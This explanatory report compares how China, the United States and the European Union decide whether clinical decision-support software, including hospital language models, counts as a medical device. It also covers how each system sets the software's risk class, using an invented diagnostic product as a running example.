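# How China and other countries regulate and test AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat

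## What medical decision software is and who regulates it

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient, to help with diagnosis or treatment. Programs that warn doctors when two drugs interact badly have existed for decades. Newer programs mark suspicious spots on lung scans. In the past few years, hospitals have also begun to use language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can answer in ordinary sentences (Chinese documents usually call them "large models"). A doctor can give a language model a patient's record and get back a list of possible diseases and a treatment plan.

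The law may treat medical decision software as a medical device, which in most countries needs some form of approval before sale, or as part of medical practice, which falls under the rules for hospitals and doctors. Software that the public can use online may count as an internet AI service. Some software falls under no special rule, and a single product can fall under several sets of rules at once.

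### From drug alerts to language models

Early systems ran on rules that people wrote by hand. Zhao (2026), in *White Paper on AI Healthcare Governance*, traces them to the 1960s and names INTERNIST-1 and Stanford's MYCIN, which imitated a doctor's reasoning with "if-then" statements. They handled uncertainty badly, and their knowledge was hard to keep up to date. Stored rules are much better suited to checking prescriptions. The National Health Commission's November 2024 guide to uses of AI in health care, *卫生健康行业人工智能应用场景参考指引*, describes software that compares a prescription with drug labels and treatment guidelines as the doctor writes it, checks for drug interactions, and warns of problems before the patient pays. A pharmacist reviews the prescription with the software's help.

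Image readers came with deep learning, which spread in medicine after 2012. A network learns what a lung nodule looks like from many scans on which doctors have marked the nodules, rather than from a written description, and then marks new scans itself. Each program does one narrow job. Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Approval of AI-Based Medical Devices in China From 2020 to 2025*, counted 154 AI devices with Chinese approval by the end of June 2025. Of these, 96 used CT scans as a data source, and 14 were programs for finding lung nodules.

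Language models have a much wider range of uses. The National Health Commission's guide includes an assistant for general practitioners that analyses a patient's complaint, history, examination and test results, then recommends diagnoses, further tests, drugs or a referral. It also lists software that drafts medical records and chatbots that answer patients' questions about symptoms. Chinese hospitals already use such systems daily. China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026) describes Med-Go, a model developed by doctors at Shanghai's East Hospital. It retrieves a patient's history during the consultation and makes suggestions in complicated cases, and it now runs in 46 community health centres and more than 30 major hospitals elsewhere. West China Hospital in Chengdu reports that its own system wrote more than 1.1 million medical records in 2025 and saved over 300,000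 hours of doctors' time, or about 16 minutes a record. These figures come from the hospital itself and don't measure how accurate the records were.

### The sample product

To illustrate the rules, this section uses an invented product, a language model inside a county hospital's records system. It reads the doctor's notes, the laboratory results and the text of imaging reports, and returns a ranked list of diagnoses and a suggested treatment.

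Suppose a 61-year-old man has had a cough and a fever for three weeks, and his doctor types this in. His blood tests show inflammation, and the radiologist reports a patchy shadow in the right upper lung on the CT scan. The sample product might list bacterial pneumonia, tuberculosis and lung cancer, in that order, and suggest an antibiotic and a sputum test. The doctor can accept, change or ignore the suggestion.

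The basic version, which gets CT findings only from the radiologist's description, has two variants. The CT variant also reads the image itself. The patient app lets patients use the same model directly by typing in their symptoms and uploading their test results at home.

### How device regulators describe a product

Much of device law depends on a product's *intended purpose*, the medical use that its maker claims for it. This claim can be narrow. For example, the Beijing Municipal Government published a list of registrations that includes InferRead CT Lung, a program that displays and measures chest CT images and automatically finds lung nodules of 4 mm or more. The entry limits its use to doctors with the proper training, who may not rely on it alone for a clinical decision.

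InferRead is also *standalone software*, meaning that it is a medical device in its own right and not part of a machine. The program that sharpens the picture inside a CT scanner, by contrast, is a software component, and the regulator assesses it along with the scanner. In China, a device of medium or high risk needs an approval called *registration* before it can be sold. To get it, the maker normally has to go through *clinical evaluation*, which assesses whether clinical data show that the device is safe and effective. The data can come from a clinical trial or from a comparison with a similar product already on the market. Some simpler products are exempt from clinical evaluation.

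How much a program contributes to the decision matters too. The *人工智能医疗器械注册审查指导原则*, China's 2022 guideline for reviewing AI medical devices, compares software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment to an "assistant" and software that only supplies information to a "tool". Software that takes measurements automatically is ordinarily a tool, but it counts as an assistant if the measurement largely determines the decision, as the calculated blood flow through a narrowed heart artery can. The sample product is an assistant because it proposes both diagnosis and treatment.

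Regulators and researchers describe the errors of such software with two numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of sick patients whom a test flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy patients whom it clears. Take 1,000 people, 100 of them sick, and an invented program that scores 90% on both:

| | Program flags | Program clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 90 | 10 (missed) | 100 |
| Healthy | 90 (false alarms) | 810 | 900 |
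| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Half of the people the program flags are healthy, because healthy people outnumber sick ones nine to one. If only 10 of the 1,000 people were sick, the program would flag 9 of them along with 99 healthy people, so fewer than one in ten of the people flagged would be sick. A program that works well in a specialist clinic can therefore produce mostly false alarms in a screening service, even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

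The maker can usually improve one number by letting the other get worse. If the program flags fainter shadows, for example, it misses fewer tumours but raises more false alarms. Which error is worse depends on the disease. The 2022 guideline warns that a missed case can delay treatment, which matters most when the disease progresses quickly, and that a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment.

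### Why a language model is hard to fit into device law

Under the 2022 guideline, the name of a standalone AI product normally states its input data, target disease and purpose, as in "pulmonary nodule CT image auxiliary detection software". A language model has too many uses to describe this way. The sample product accepts whatever the doctor types, covers any disease a county hospital might see, and helps with everything from diagnosis to prescribing. The maker could claim a narrower use, such as help with chest complaints only, but the text box would still accept a question about a rash.

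The more diseases a product claims to detect, the more evidence it needs. If a fair test of one disease takes 100 sick patients, a separate test for each of 300 diseases takes 30,000. Someone also has to decide how high on the product's list a disease must appear to count as flagged before sensitivity and specificity mean anything. Without that cut-off, it is unclear whether the sample product has flagged lung cancer when it lists it third. If any place on the list counts, the maker can raise sensitivity by making the list longer, but this also produces more false alarms.

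A language model's answers also vary, partly because it builds a reply piece by piece and commonly makes a weighted random choice among the likely continuations. Given the same patient record twice, it can list pneumonia first one time and tuberculosis first the next. The maker can switch off the random choice, but a slight rewording of the notes may still change the order. Chinese reviewers consider repeatability, among other measures, when they assess an AI device. For software that reads medical images, testers can simply run the same scan twice and compare the marks. Written advice is harder to compare, because two answers can mean the same thing in entirely different sentences, while a change to a single dose can be dangerous.

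The supplier can also change the model. The registration entry for InferRead CT Lung specifies release version 3, on an installation USB stick. A language model, by contrast, often runs on its supplier's servers, and the supplier can replace it without the hospital noticing. A company that builds a medical product on another firm's model may not notice either. In China, a change that affects a device's safety or effectiveness needs fresh approval, but this requirement works only if the maker knows about the change and controls it.

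None of this is a ban. The guideline dates from March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and was written mainly for neural networks that learn from labelled examples. Makers of other kinds of AI are to follow the parts that apply and explain which parts do not. Because the guideline is only guidance, applicants may use another method that meets the regulations if they have enough evidence to support it.

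The approvals so far reflect the older technology. All 154 devices that Zhang and Yan found worked from images or from signals such as heart tracings, and all were for health professionals. The absence of text-only products does not mean much, because the study covered only devices within the scope of the 2022 guideline, which applies to software that works mainly from data that medical devices produce. A program that read only doctors' notes would not have been counted. Large models are now entering the device system through products that read images. In July 2026, 经济参考报's *多款产品获市场准入 AI医疗器械商业化提速* (2026), a report in a Chinese business newspaper, described a chest CT program for several diseases from United Imaging Intelligence, the first product based on a medical large model to enter China's special review for innovative devices. Of the sample product's versions, the CT variant most resembles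 this program.

### Who regulates what

China divides the work among three main regulators. The National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), which oversees drugs and medical devices, regulates the software as a product. Its Center for Medical Device Evaluation (CMDE) reviews applications, and the NMPA supervises devices after they are sold. Inspectors also visit manufacturers. Since 1 November 2026 they have used a new list of 203 items for standalone software, 41 of them "key", according to a news agency report, 中国新闻网's *国家药监局印发《医疗器械生产质量管理规范独立软件检查指导原则》* (2026). Nine days later the NMPA's inspection centre added a checklist for AI devices, which 医疗器械创新网's *《人工智能医疗器械检查要点》发布* (2026) describes as covering both standalone software and components. These powers apply only if the software is legally a medical device, which depends largely on what data it processes and what it does with them.

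The National Health Commission (NHC), the ministry that supervises hospitals and doctors, regulates how they use the software in care, including whether AI may replace a doctor in prescribing. NMPA approval of a product does not decide these questions. The NHC also has a guide to AI uses, but inclusion in it does not mean that any product is approved.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates AI services that the public can use, and shares oversight of AI and data with the industry ministry. The CAC and other authorities issued the country's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. When patients use a generative AI system directly, national standards also require notifying users, moderating content and labelling AI-written text, according to the law firm Fangda Partners in Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026).

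The three areas overlap. For example, the law firm Zhong Lun writes in Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2026* (2026) that an AI symptom checker inside an online hospital can come under the rules for device software, online medical care, personal information and recommendation algorithms at once. The CAC and the industry ministry lead joint enforcement campaigns, but in practice they defer to the NMPA and other specialist authorities on health matters, according to Fangda in Chambers.

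The NHC therefore has authority over the sample product from the day the hospital starts using it, and the NMPA does too if the software is a medical device. The CAC's rules for public services probably matter little while only hospital staff can use the product. The NMPA has much stronger grounds to regulate the CT variant, because that software interprets the scan itself. The CAC's rules become relevant for the patient app, while the NHC may have less authority over it if no hospital or doctor takes part.

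Other countries divide the work differently:

- In the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and by October 2023 it had cleared or approved 691 that use AI, by the figure Zhang and Yan cite.
- The European Union has no single device agency, and independent organisations called notified bodies check most devices of higher risk before sale.
- Britain's device regulator is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).
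- South Korea gives the task to its Ministry of Food and Drug Safety.
- Japan's health ministry, 厚生労働省, in *プログラムの医療機器該当性に関するガイドラインについて* (2021), issued a guideline on which programs count as devices.
- Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration leaves low-risk general health apps outside its device rules, as the trade association APACMed explains in *基于 IMDRF 视角下的中国医疗器械软件分类的政策建议* (2022).

Most regulators treat medical AI as an aid and expect a doctor to sign off on its result and bear the legal responsibility, according to *人工智能医疗监管与治理创新* (陈 and 王, 2024). The same article notes an exception for tuberculosis, which the World Health Organization has recommended letting software diagnose on its own. China's ethical guidelines for research on AI imaging, issued in August 2026, likewise say that AI output may not serve as a final diagnosis (Xinhua, *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical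 imaging*, 2026). This approach suits the hospital version of the sample product, where a doctor reads every answer, but a patient using the app at home has no doctor to sign off.

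## When software counts as a medical device

Whether software counts as a medical device depends first on its intended purpose. Under the Chinese rules, intended purpose separates medical devices from general wellness products, according to HLC's *China's digital therapeutics and AI in health care*, a law firm's guide.

Purpose is only one factor in whether a hospital language model counts as a medical device. The sample product suggests diagnoses and treatments, so its purpose is medical in any country. Chinese regulators also consider where its data come from. In the United States, the classification also depends on the data, who receives the advice, and whether that person can check it. European law relies almost entirely on purpose, so it covers the most software.

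### China's test

In July 2021, the NMPA published guiding principles for deciding when AI medical software counts as a medical device. The principles apply to a "standalone piece of software based on medical device data" that uses AI for a medical purpose (English wording from Mok, 2021, *Guiding Principles for Classifying and Defining Artificial Intelligence Medical Software Products*). Such software is a device only if it processes medical device data, its core function is to process or analyse those data, and the result serves a medical use.

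*深度学习辅助决策医疗器械软件审评要点*, a set of Chinese review points from 2019 for deep-learning software, defines "medical device data" as medical images and other medical data that medical devices generate, such as CT scans and heart tracings. The 2022 guideline for reviewing AI devices also includes objective data that ordinary equipment produces for a medical use, so a photograph of a rash from a normal digital camera can count if the software uses it to diagnose skin disease.

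A patient's complaint is not device data under this definition, because no device produced it. The conclusion of an imaging report, such as "patchy shadow in the right upper lung", is not device data either, because it is a radiologist's judgement about the scanner's image. A program that reads only complaints and report conclusions therefore falls outside the 2021 definition, even if it recommends chemotherapy.

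The other two conditions exclude software that handles device data for non-medical purposes. For example, a hospital program that counts the images each CT scanner produces in order to plan repairs is not a medical device. It processes device data, but nobody uses the result to diagnose or treat a patient. By contrast, HLC gives the example of an algorithm that does count as a device because it analyses device data to support a diagnosis.

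Many products combine medical device data with other data. The 2019 review points treat software as "based on medical device data" whether it uses such data alone or together with other data, so a program that reads scans stays in this category even if it also uses the patient's history. The review points, which tell reviewers how to assess decision-support devices, don't say how large a part the device data must play before processing them becomes the core function. This is hard to decide for a language model that reads a whole patient record.

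*人工智能医疗器械应用及发展研究报告* (APACMed and Tsinghua University, 2026) presents an emerging international consensus that software belongs under device rules if its core function is to process, measure or model data from medical devices for a medical purpose. This test fairly describes the Chinese position, but it only partly describes American law and hardly describes European law, because a European regulator can classify software as a device without asking whether a medical device produced its data.

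The Chinese test has a practical advantage, since an official can usually find out what a program reads without judging how good its advice is. It also has some safety justification, because software that works from a radiologist's report can't misread the scan. But the software can still draw the wrong conclusion from a correct report. A program that reads the word "pneumonia" and recommends ten times the right dose of an antibiotic is as dangerous as one that finds the pneumonia on the scan and makes the same mistake.

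### Has China changed the test for large models?

The NMPA may have issued new rules on medical large models, but the public evidence is thin. In July 2026 经济参考报 reported that it had. The newspaper mentioned the rules in half a sentence, alongside a plan by seven ministries for the pharmaceutical industry, and said such policies gave the AI device industry clearer direction on review, daily compliance and marketing. It gave no title, date or provisions for the rules, and did not specify which models they cover, what risk class they assign or whether they replace the 2021 test.

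Several other documents from the period mention large models or AI devices but don't address when software counts as a medical device. According to Li (2026), in *'AI+Drug Regulation' Roadmap Unveiled*, the NMPA's "AI+drug regulation" guidelines of April 2026 call for specialised large models as tools for the regulator's own work. The inspection checklist of November 2026 concerns how companies make AI products that are already classed as devices. According to 医疗器械创新网, inspectors are to look for risks such as poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in a model and theft of the model.

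Another standard covers pre-trained models, including large language models. APACMed and Tsinghua say it sets quality requirements and evaluation methods, though their footnote lists it as a draft for comment. Such a standard helps a maker test a model, but it doesn't determine whether the model needs registration.

The same report says that makers of medical large models offered to the public must both satisfy the device review and file their algorithms with the internet regulator, which it calls "dual compliance". Makers could take this to mean that every such model is a device. But APACMed and Tsinghua define AI devices by their use of device data, so a model that works only from typed text would not need the device review. The statement makes more sense if it covers only models that already meet that definition.

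The NMPA has publicly answered this question for another new technology, brain-computer interfaces. In June 2026 it released two guiding principles, one on classifying the devices and one on naming them (Wang, 2026, *NMPA rolls out guiding principles for brain-computer interface devices*). They define the devices by their functions, which are to measure signals from the central nervous system, decode them in real time and let the patient interact with external equipment. In a similar document for large models, the NMPA would have to state whether a model that reads only text is a medical device.

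*Technical Exploration of Classification Management for Medical AI Large Models*, by Jiang, Liu and colleagues, draws on foreign practice to propose how China should decide whether a medical large model is a device and which class it belongs to. The proposals don't bind the NMPA, but they suggest that people who work on device classification didn't regard the 2021 principles as final.

United Imaging Intelligence's chest CT program is based on a large model, but it doesn't settle the matter either, because it reads scans and so would be a device under the 2021 test whatever kind of model it contained.

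A maker who is unsure can ask for an official ruling. 北京市药品监督管理局's *医疗器械分类界定一本通（2024年）* (2024), a handbook from Beijing's drug and device regulator, explains the procedure. The maker registers on the website of the National Institutes for Food and Drug Control and files a form with photographs or a video of the product, its proposed technical requirements and its instructions for use. If the product is new, the maker also compares it with products already on the market and with the entries in the official device catalogue. Applications have been fully electronic since February 2024. The institutes publish summaries of past rulings, and other makers can compare their own products with these.

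The technical requirements and instructions are probably the most important part of the file for the maker of a hospital language model, because they define the product's input and claimed functions, which decide the ruling.

### The four American criteria

American law starts from a broad definition of a device and then takes certain software out of it. Congress did this in December 2016 through the 21st Century Cures Act, as FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) explains. Decision support is one of the exclusions. To qualify, the software has to meet all four of these criteria:

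1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a device that tests samples such as blood, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as studies and treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or makes recommendations to one, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
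4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendation, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely mainly on the software.

The first criterion resembles the Chinese test because both treat software that analyzes scans as a medical device. They differ over laboratory results. The FDA treats a single result, such as one blood glucose value, as medical information that doctors ordinarily discuss with each other, but it treats the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Software can therefore use a patient's blood count and still meet the first two criteria.

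Most of the argument has been about the third criterion. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) interpreted "recommendations" narrowly. Software that gave a doctor a list of suitable options could qualify for the exemption, but software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment could not. Software for urgent decisions, such as a warning that a patient is about to have a stroke, was also excluded from the exemption. One of the agency's reasons was *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. A doctor may simply accept a single suggestion but has to choose from a list.

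Under this interpretation, if treatment guidelines supported only one drug for a patient, a program that recommended that drug was a device. The maker could avoid that classification by having the program also list an inferior drug, though this was unlikely to make the patient safer.

In January 2026 the FDA revised the guidance to deal with such cases. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This is *enforcement discretion*, a regulator's stated decision not to enforce a requirement against certain products. The software is still legally a device, and the FDA could reverse this decision by revising the guidance again, without a new law from Congress.

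The change is easiest to use for a narrow program. The maker of software for one disease can use the treatment guidelines to establish when only one treatment is suitable. A language model that covers every disease in a hospital will give single answers in some cases where one treatment is right and in others where doctors have several good choices. Its maker would have to make the model reliably tell these cases apart to stay within the FDA's policy.

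The fourth criterion is even harder for a language model to meet. The FDA wants doctors to have a plain description of how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it was developed on and how well it performed in validation. A program built on written rules can show which rule it applied, but a language model's explanation is also generated text and may not reflect what led the model to its answer.

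If "the basis" means the medical grounds for the advice, a language model can meet the criterion by quoting the patient's results and the relevant guideline, both of which the doctor can check. If it means how the software arrived at the advice, hardly any language model could qualify. APACMed and Tsinghua take the stricter view of the 2026 revision, saying it brings medical advice software with "black box" features firmly under regulation. The statute's wording leaves more room, because its test is whether the professional can review the basis for the *recommendation*, and doctors often check a colleague's advice against the evidence without knowing how the colleague thought of it. A maker who relied on this argument would still be taking a risk, because the FDA also asks for information about the algorithm.

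Congress also allowed the FDA to return an excluded kind of decision support software to device regulation by formal order if the agency finds that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### Europe's broader definition

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, preventing, predicting, monitoring or treating disease. The regulation has no exemption for software that gives advice a doctor can check.

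The Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national regulators that the European Commission chairs, issued guidance on applying this definition to software in 2019 and revised it in 2025. Under the guidance, software is a medical device if it does more with data than store it, transmit it or carry out a simple search, does so for the benefit of individual patients, and has a medical purpose intended by its maker. A program that finds a patient's old records by name is not a device because it only performs a simple search. A program that calculates infection rates for a whole region is not a device either, because it does not serve individual patients. A program that interprets one patient's record to suggest a diagnosis meets all three conditions.

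In 2017, the EU's highest court ruled on a much simpler kind of decision support under the older device directive. Snitem, a French trade association, and Philips France had challenged French rules that required certification of software for prescribing drugs. The court held that software is a device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions, contraindications (reasons the patient shouldn't take a drug) or excessive doses, even if it doesn't act on the patient's body. The court also accepted that some parts of a program can be devices while others are not.

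The three systems therefore treat even common drug alerts differently. In Europe, they are devices if they use the patient's data. In the United States, they can qualify for the exclusion because a doctor can look up the interaction and see why the warning appeared. In China, a checker that compares the text of a prescription with drug labels doesn't process device data, so the 2021 definition doesn't cover it.

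### The sample product under the three tests

The man with the three-week cough, for whom the sample product suggests an antibiotic and a sputum test, shows how much depends on details.

| Version | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads notes and report conclusions only | Outside the 2021 definition | Excluded only if it meets all four criteria | Device |
| Also reads laboratory values | Uncertain | Same as above | Device |
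| Also reads the CT image | Device | Device | Device |

In China, laboratory values make the sample product hard to classify. The doctor's notes and the radiologist's conclusion are not device data, but a blood analyser's reading for a marker of inflammation is, because it is objective data from a medical device. If the laboratory sends only a written conclusion, such as "results consistent with infection", the product probably stays outside the definition. If it sends the numbers, the product uses both kinds of data, and its classification depends on whether analysing those numbers is its core function.

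The maker could argue that it isn't, because most of the model's input is text, and the man's cough, fever and shadow on the lung would suggest the same three diseases without any blood test. A regulator could answer that the blood results help decide which disease comes first, and that they matter far more for other patients, such as those with anaemia, which doctors diagnose largely from a blood count. The sample product covers every disease that a county hospital sees, so the regulator would have plenty of such examples, and a careful maker would ask for a ruling.

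The CT variant is clearly a medical device in both countries, even though a radiologist also looks at the scan. It analyses the image itself to diagnose a patient, so it meets every condition in the Chinese test and fails the first American criterion for exclusion.

In the United States, whether the basic version counts as a medical device depends on what it shows the doctor. The list of three diseases fits the FDA's preference for options. The treatment advice does not, because it suggests a single course of action. The 2026 policy on single recommendations may not help, because more than one course is reasonable. A doctor might start the antibiotic at once or wait for the sputum result to rule out tuberculosis. The maker could fix this by presenting both options with the reasons for each. The product would still have to meet the fourth criterion by showing which facts in the record support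 each disease and giving the doctor the information about the algorithm that the FDA asks for.

Either of two changes would make even the basic version a device in the United States. If the maker added an alarm for imminent septic shock, the doctor would have no time to review the reasons for it. If the maker gave the product to patients, it would lose the exclusion, which covers only advice to professionals.

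These details do not change the European answer. Even if the maker removes the laboratory values, offers more options or explains the reasoning at length, the product will still interpret one patient's data for diagnosis and treatment. It would fall outside the definition only if the maker removed its medical function. A version that only stored records, or found a treatment guideline when the doctor typed in its title, would not be a device.

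The Chinese and American tests both give makers a reason to redesign their software so that it doesn't count as a medical device. In the United States, makers can do this by showing doctors more of the reasoning and more of the alternatives, which may help doctors catch errors. In China, they can have the software read a person's summary instead of the original data, but this can make the advice worse because a radiologist's two sentences contain much less information than the scan.

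### Models with no stated medical purpose

The sample product's maker sells it for use in hospitals, while a general chatbot's supplier offers it for writing, programming and answering questions, and may state in the terms of use that it does not give medical advice. If the county hospital had no special software and the doctor pasted the man's record into such a chatbot, it might return the same three diseases and the same antibiotic. The two products might even run on the same underlying model. In Europe the sample product is a device and the chatbot generally isn't, because the regulation excludes general-purpose software even when people use it in health care.

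Critics of the intended-purpose test have a good case. The test was designed for products with few uses, most of them obvious from the design. A thermometer's purpose, for example, is clear without a label. A language model's design reveals almost nothing about its medical use, so the law depends on what the supplier says. The supplier can easily add a disclaimer, but a wrong answer poses the same risk to the patient with or without one.

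If regulators instead classified models by what they can do, almost all capable language models would become medical devices, including those that people mainly use to write emails, because almost any of them can suggest a diagnosis. Each supplier would need clinical evidence for every disease that a user might ask about, and would have to renew it when the model changed. Many suppliers would probably make their models refuse medical questions, so doctors and patients would lose useful answers as well as dangerous ones. Regulators would also find it hard to explain why search engines and medical textbooks should remain free of device rules.

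Regulators can do much without going that far, because a disclaimer alone does not determine a product's intended purpose. European law also takes into account the label, the instructions and the maker's promotional material. American regulators can consider advertising and the circumstances in which a company sells its product. A supplier that advertises a "diagnostic assistant" to hospitals and connects it to their patient records has shown a medical purpose, even if its small print disclaims one. If another company builds a medical product on a general model and sells it under its own name, the device rules can apply to that company.

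Regulators that look beyond a product's label could limit the burden by following Australia's approach to wearables. Australia's regulator concentrates on wearables that could cause serious clinical harm if they failed or gave wrong information, according to APACMed. For language models, regulators could similarly focus on features such as dose recommendations and leave general explanations of disease alone.

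Products that can do much more than their stated use are harder to classify. A company might sell a hospital a language model "for drafting medical records only", but a doctor could still ask it for a diagnosis and get an answer. A regulator could reasonably ask the company to prove that the product stays within its stated use, for example by testing whether it declines such questions even when a doctor insists. This would be far cheaper than a clinical trial for every disease, and it would make the label's restriction meaningful in practice.

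Device law can do little about a doctor who uses a general chatbot on a phone, because the supplier has made no medical claim and the hospital has bought nothing. Any limit on that use has to come from the rules for doctors and hospitals.

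## How the risk class of a product is decided

Once a product counts as a medical device, its risk class determines who reviews it and how much the maker has to prove. China has three classes. For a Class I device, the lowest risk, the maker only files documents with the city's drug regulator (China Daily, 2024). Class II and III devices must be registered. Provincial regulators register Class II devices made in China, and the NMPA registers Class III devices (Chambers, *Digital Healthcare 2025*, 2025). A company also needs a licence to make Class II or III devices, but only a filing receipt to make Class I devices (Chambers, *Healthcare*, 2026).

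China decides the risk class of AI software by how well proven its algorithm is and whether it gives advice. The European Union looks mainly at the harm a wrong decision could cause, and the United States looks mainly at the controls needed to keep a type of device safe.

### China's maturity rule

The NMPA's 2021 principles on AI medical software, which define when such software is a device, also set its class:

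| | Advises on diagnosis or treatment | Supplies reference information only |
|---|---|---|
| Immature algorithm | Class III | Class II |
| Mature algorithm | Class given in the device catalogue | Class given in the device catalogue |

Advice includes identifying a lesion's features, judging its type, guiding medication and drawing up a treatment plan, according to *AI Medical Devices and SaMDs* (Xu and Li, 2021). Reference information means the results of data processing and measurement. A new program that reports a lung nodule's diameter is therefore normally Class II, and one that judges the nodule likely to be cancer is Class III, even if both use the same neural network. However, the 2022 guideline treats a measurement as advice if it largely settles the decision.

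In the wording that APACMed reproduces, an algorithm is immature if it has not reached the market or if its safety and effectiveness are not yet fully proven, so an algorithm already on sale can still be immature. The principles refer to maturity "in medical application", so a method that works well on lung scans may still be immature for liver scans. They do not specify how many patients, years on the market or successful trials would make an algorithm mature.

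The first product of its kind can't count as mature, because the definition requires that it has already been sold. If it gives advice, it starts in Class III, even if the disease is minor. Later products of the same kind may be placed in a lower class, but only if the catalogue lists one for them.

Officials judge maturity when they decide a product's class, and no separate body certifies it. The NMPA issues the catalogue with help from a technical committee on classification. The maker of a new product that isn't in the catalogue can apply directly for Class III registration or first ask for a ruling on the class. From 2020 to July 2022, the committee ruled on 184 software products, according to APACMed. It recommended Class III for 49 and Class II for 68, and found that 62 were not devices and 5 did not count as devices on their own. These figures cover all medical software, so they don't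 show how often AI products were placed in Class II.

### Can software that only supports a doctor be Class II?

Legal summaries give different classes for AI that assists decisions, because the class depends partly on whether the algorithm is mature. Cisema, a consultancy, writes that AI devices that assist decisions fall under Class III, which is right for immature algorithms. The law firm Fangda, in Chambers, lists diagnostic decision support among the types of mature software that the catalogue can place in either Class II or Class III.

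The word "assist" adds to the confusion. Under the Chinese rule, an immature product falls in the higher class if it assists a decision, even though a program that assists a doctor sounds less risky than one that decides alone. In the 2019 review points, "assist" refers to software that gives advice, not to functions such as outlining or measuring an organ on a scan.

The catalogue uses a different distinction. An explanatory note in its 2017 software chapter places diagnostic software in Class II if it offers suggestions without stating a conclusion, and in Class III if it automatically identifies a lesion and gives a clear diagnostic prompt. But under the 2021 principles, the catalogue is used only for mature algorithms, so a new AI adviser does not fall into Class II just because it leaves the conclusion to the doctor.

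Software that supports a doctor can be Class II if it supplies information without advice, or if it uses a mature algorithm and matches a Class II entry in the catalogue. A new hospital language model that recommends antibiotics meets neither condition, so it does not qualify as Class II.

A program can be in Class III even if its registration entry warns against relying on it alone. InferRead CT Pneumonia, approved in March 2021, helps doctors sort suspected COVID-19 patients and assess how ill confirmed patients are. It is in Class III, although its registration entry, published by the Beijing Municipal Government, has the same warning as the entry for InferRead CT Lung. The NMPA also advised the maker to keep studying how well the algorithm works on new data and to review the product's use every year.

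### The catalogue and the 2025 draft

The catalogue's software chapter divides products into 6 main categories and 13 subcategories by their purpose and by whether they process images, other data or both. Officials match a product against these descriptions, which can produce odd results. Software that plans surgery from images is Class III, except in dentistry and in ear, nose and throat surgery, where it is Class II. APACMed describes a program that only measures X-rays before an operation but is Class III in China because it matches the words "surgical planning". The same product was registered in Europe as Class I.

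The NMPA sometimes lowers a device's class. In its catalogue changes of 30 December 2025, it moved manual wheelchairs from Class II to Class I and middle-ear ventilation tubes from Class III to Class II. Makers keep their existing certificates until those expire, then renew or file under the new class. The changes covered 31 types of device, none of them in the catalogue's software chapter.

The catalogue is based on general classification rules from 2015, which the NMPA has been revising. The draft of April 2025 would put standalone software in Class II if it has a slight effect on medical results and in Class III if the effect is important. The draft has no Class I for software. The drafters left "slight" and "important" undefined because they found no precise standard that would suit every device. They referred to the catalogue instead. If a product fits two classes, the higher one applies.

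The draft left its start date blank. Global Law Office's August 2026 account of the risk classes, published in Chambers, doesn't mention a new version, which is weak evidence that the 2015 rules still apply. Which version applies makes little difference for software, because both leave out Class I for standalone software and the draft does not replace the 2021 maturity test.

### Rule 11 in Europe

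The EU has four device classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Makers of ordinary Class I software declare for themselves that it meets the law, while a notified body must check software in the other three classes. Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation sets the class of most medical software.

Under this rule, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally Class IIa. It is Class IIb if such a decision could seriously worsen a patient's health or lead to surgery, and Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors the body's processes is also Class IIa, or Class IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is Class I.

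Read literally, the rule could put almost any diagnostic program in Class III, since a doctor who trusts a wrong answer about a headache might miss a brain haemorrhage. MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019) makes the rule more workable by also considering how much the software contributes to the decision. It adapts a grid from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators:

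| Patient's condition | Software diagnoses or treats | Software guides the next steps | Software only informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The guidance isn't legally binding, but it gives makers and notified bodies a common starting point. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the regulation.

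Rule 11 is much stricter than the directive it replaced. Under the old directive, an app that photographed moles and estimated the chance of melanoma was Class I, according to official examples that APACMed collected. Under Rule 11, it would be at least Class IIa, and probably higher because a missed melanoma can kill. An app that predicts fertile days to help a couple conceive remains Class I.

The same product can therefore be in a higher or lower risk class in China than in Europe. A new AI program that suggests treatment for mild acne would be Class III in China if it works from photographs, because its algorithm is immature, but probably Class IIa in Europe. A mature program that suggests a diagnosis of heart attack could be Class II in China if it fits the catalogue's description, but Class IIb or III in Europe.

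### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has its own "high-risk" category. It includes AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if a notified body has to check the device. Almost all AI software in Class IIa or above meets this condition, so a Class IIa program can be a fairly low-risk device and still be a high-risk AI system. Most Class I software does not, but a separate list in the Act makes AI that sorts emergency patients high-risk whatever its device class.

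The maker of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality and representativeness of the training data, and build in automatic logging. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it and, where necessary, override it. Hospitals must assign trained staff to that oversight, among other duties. Much of this overlaps with device law, so the notified body checks both sets of requirements in one procedure.

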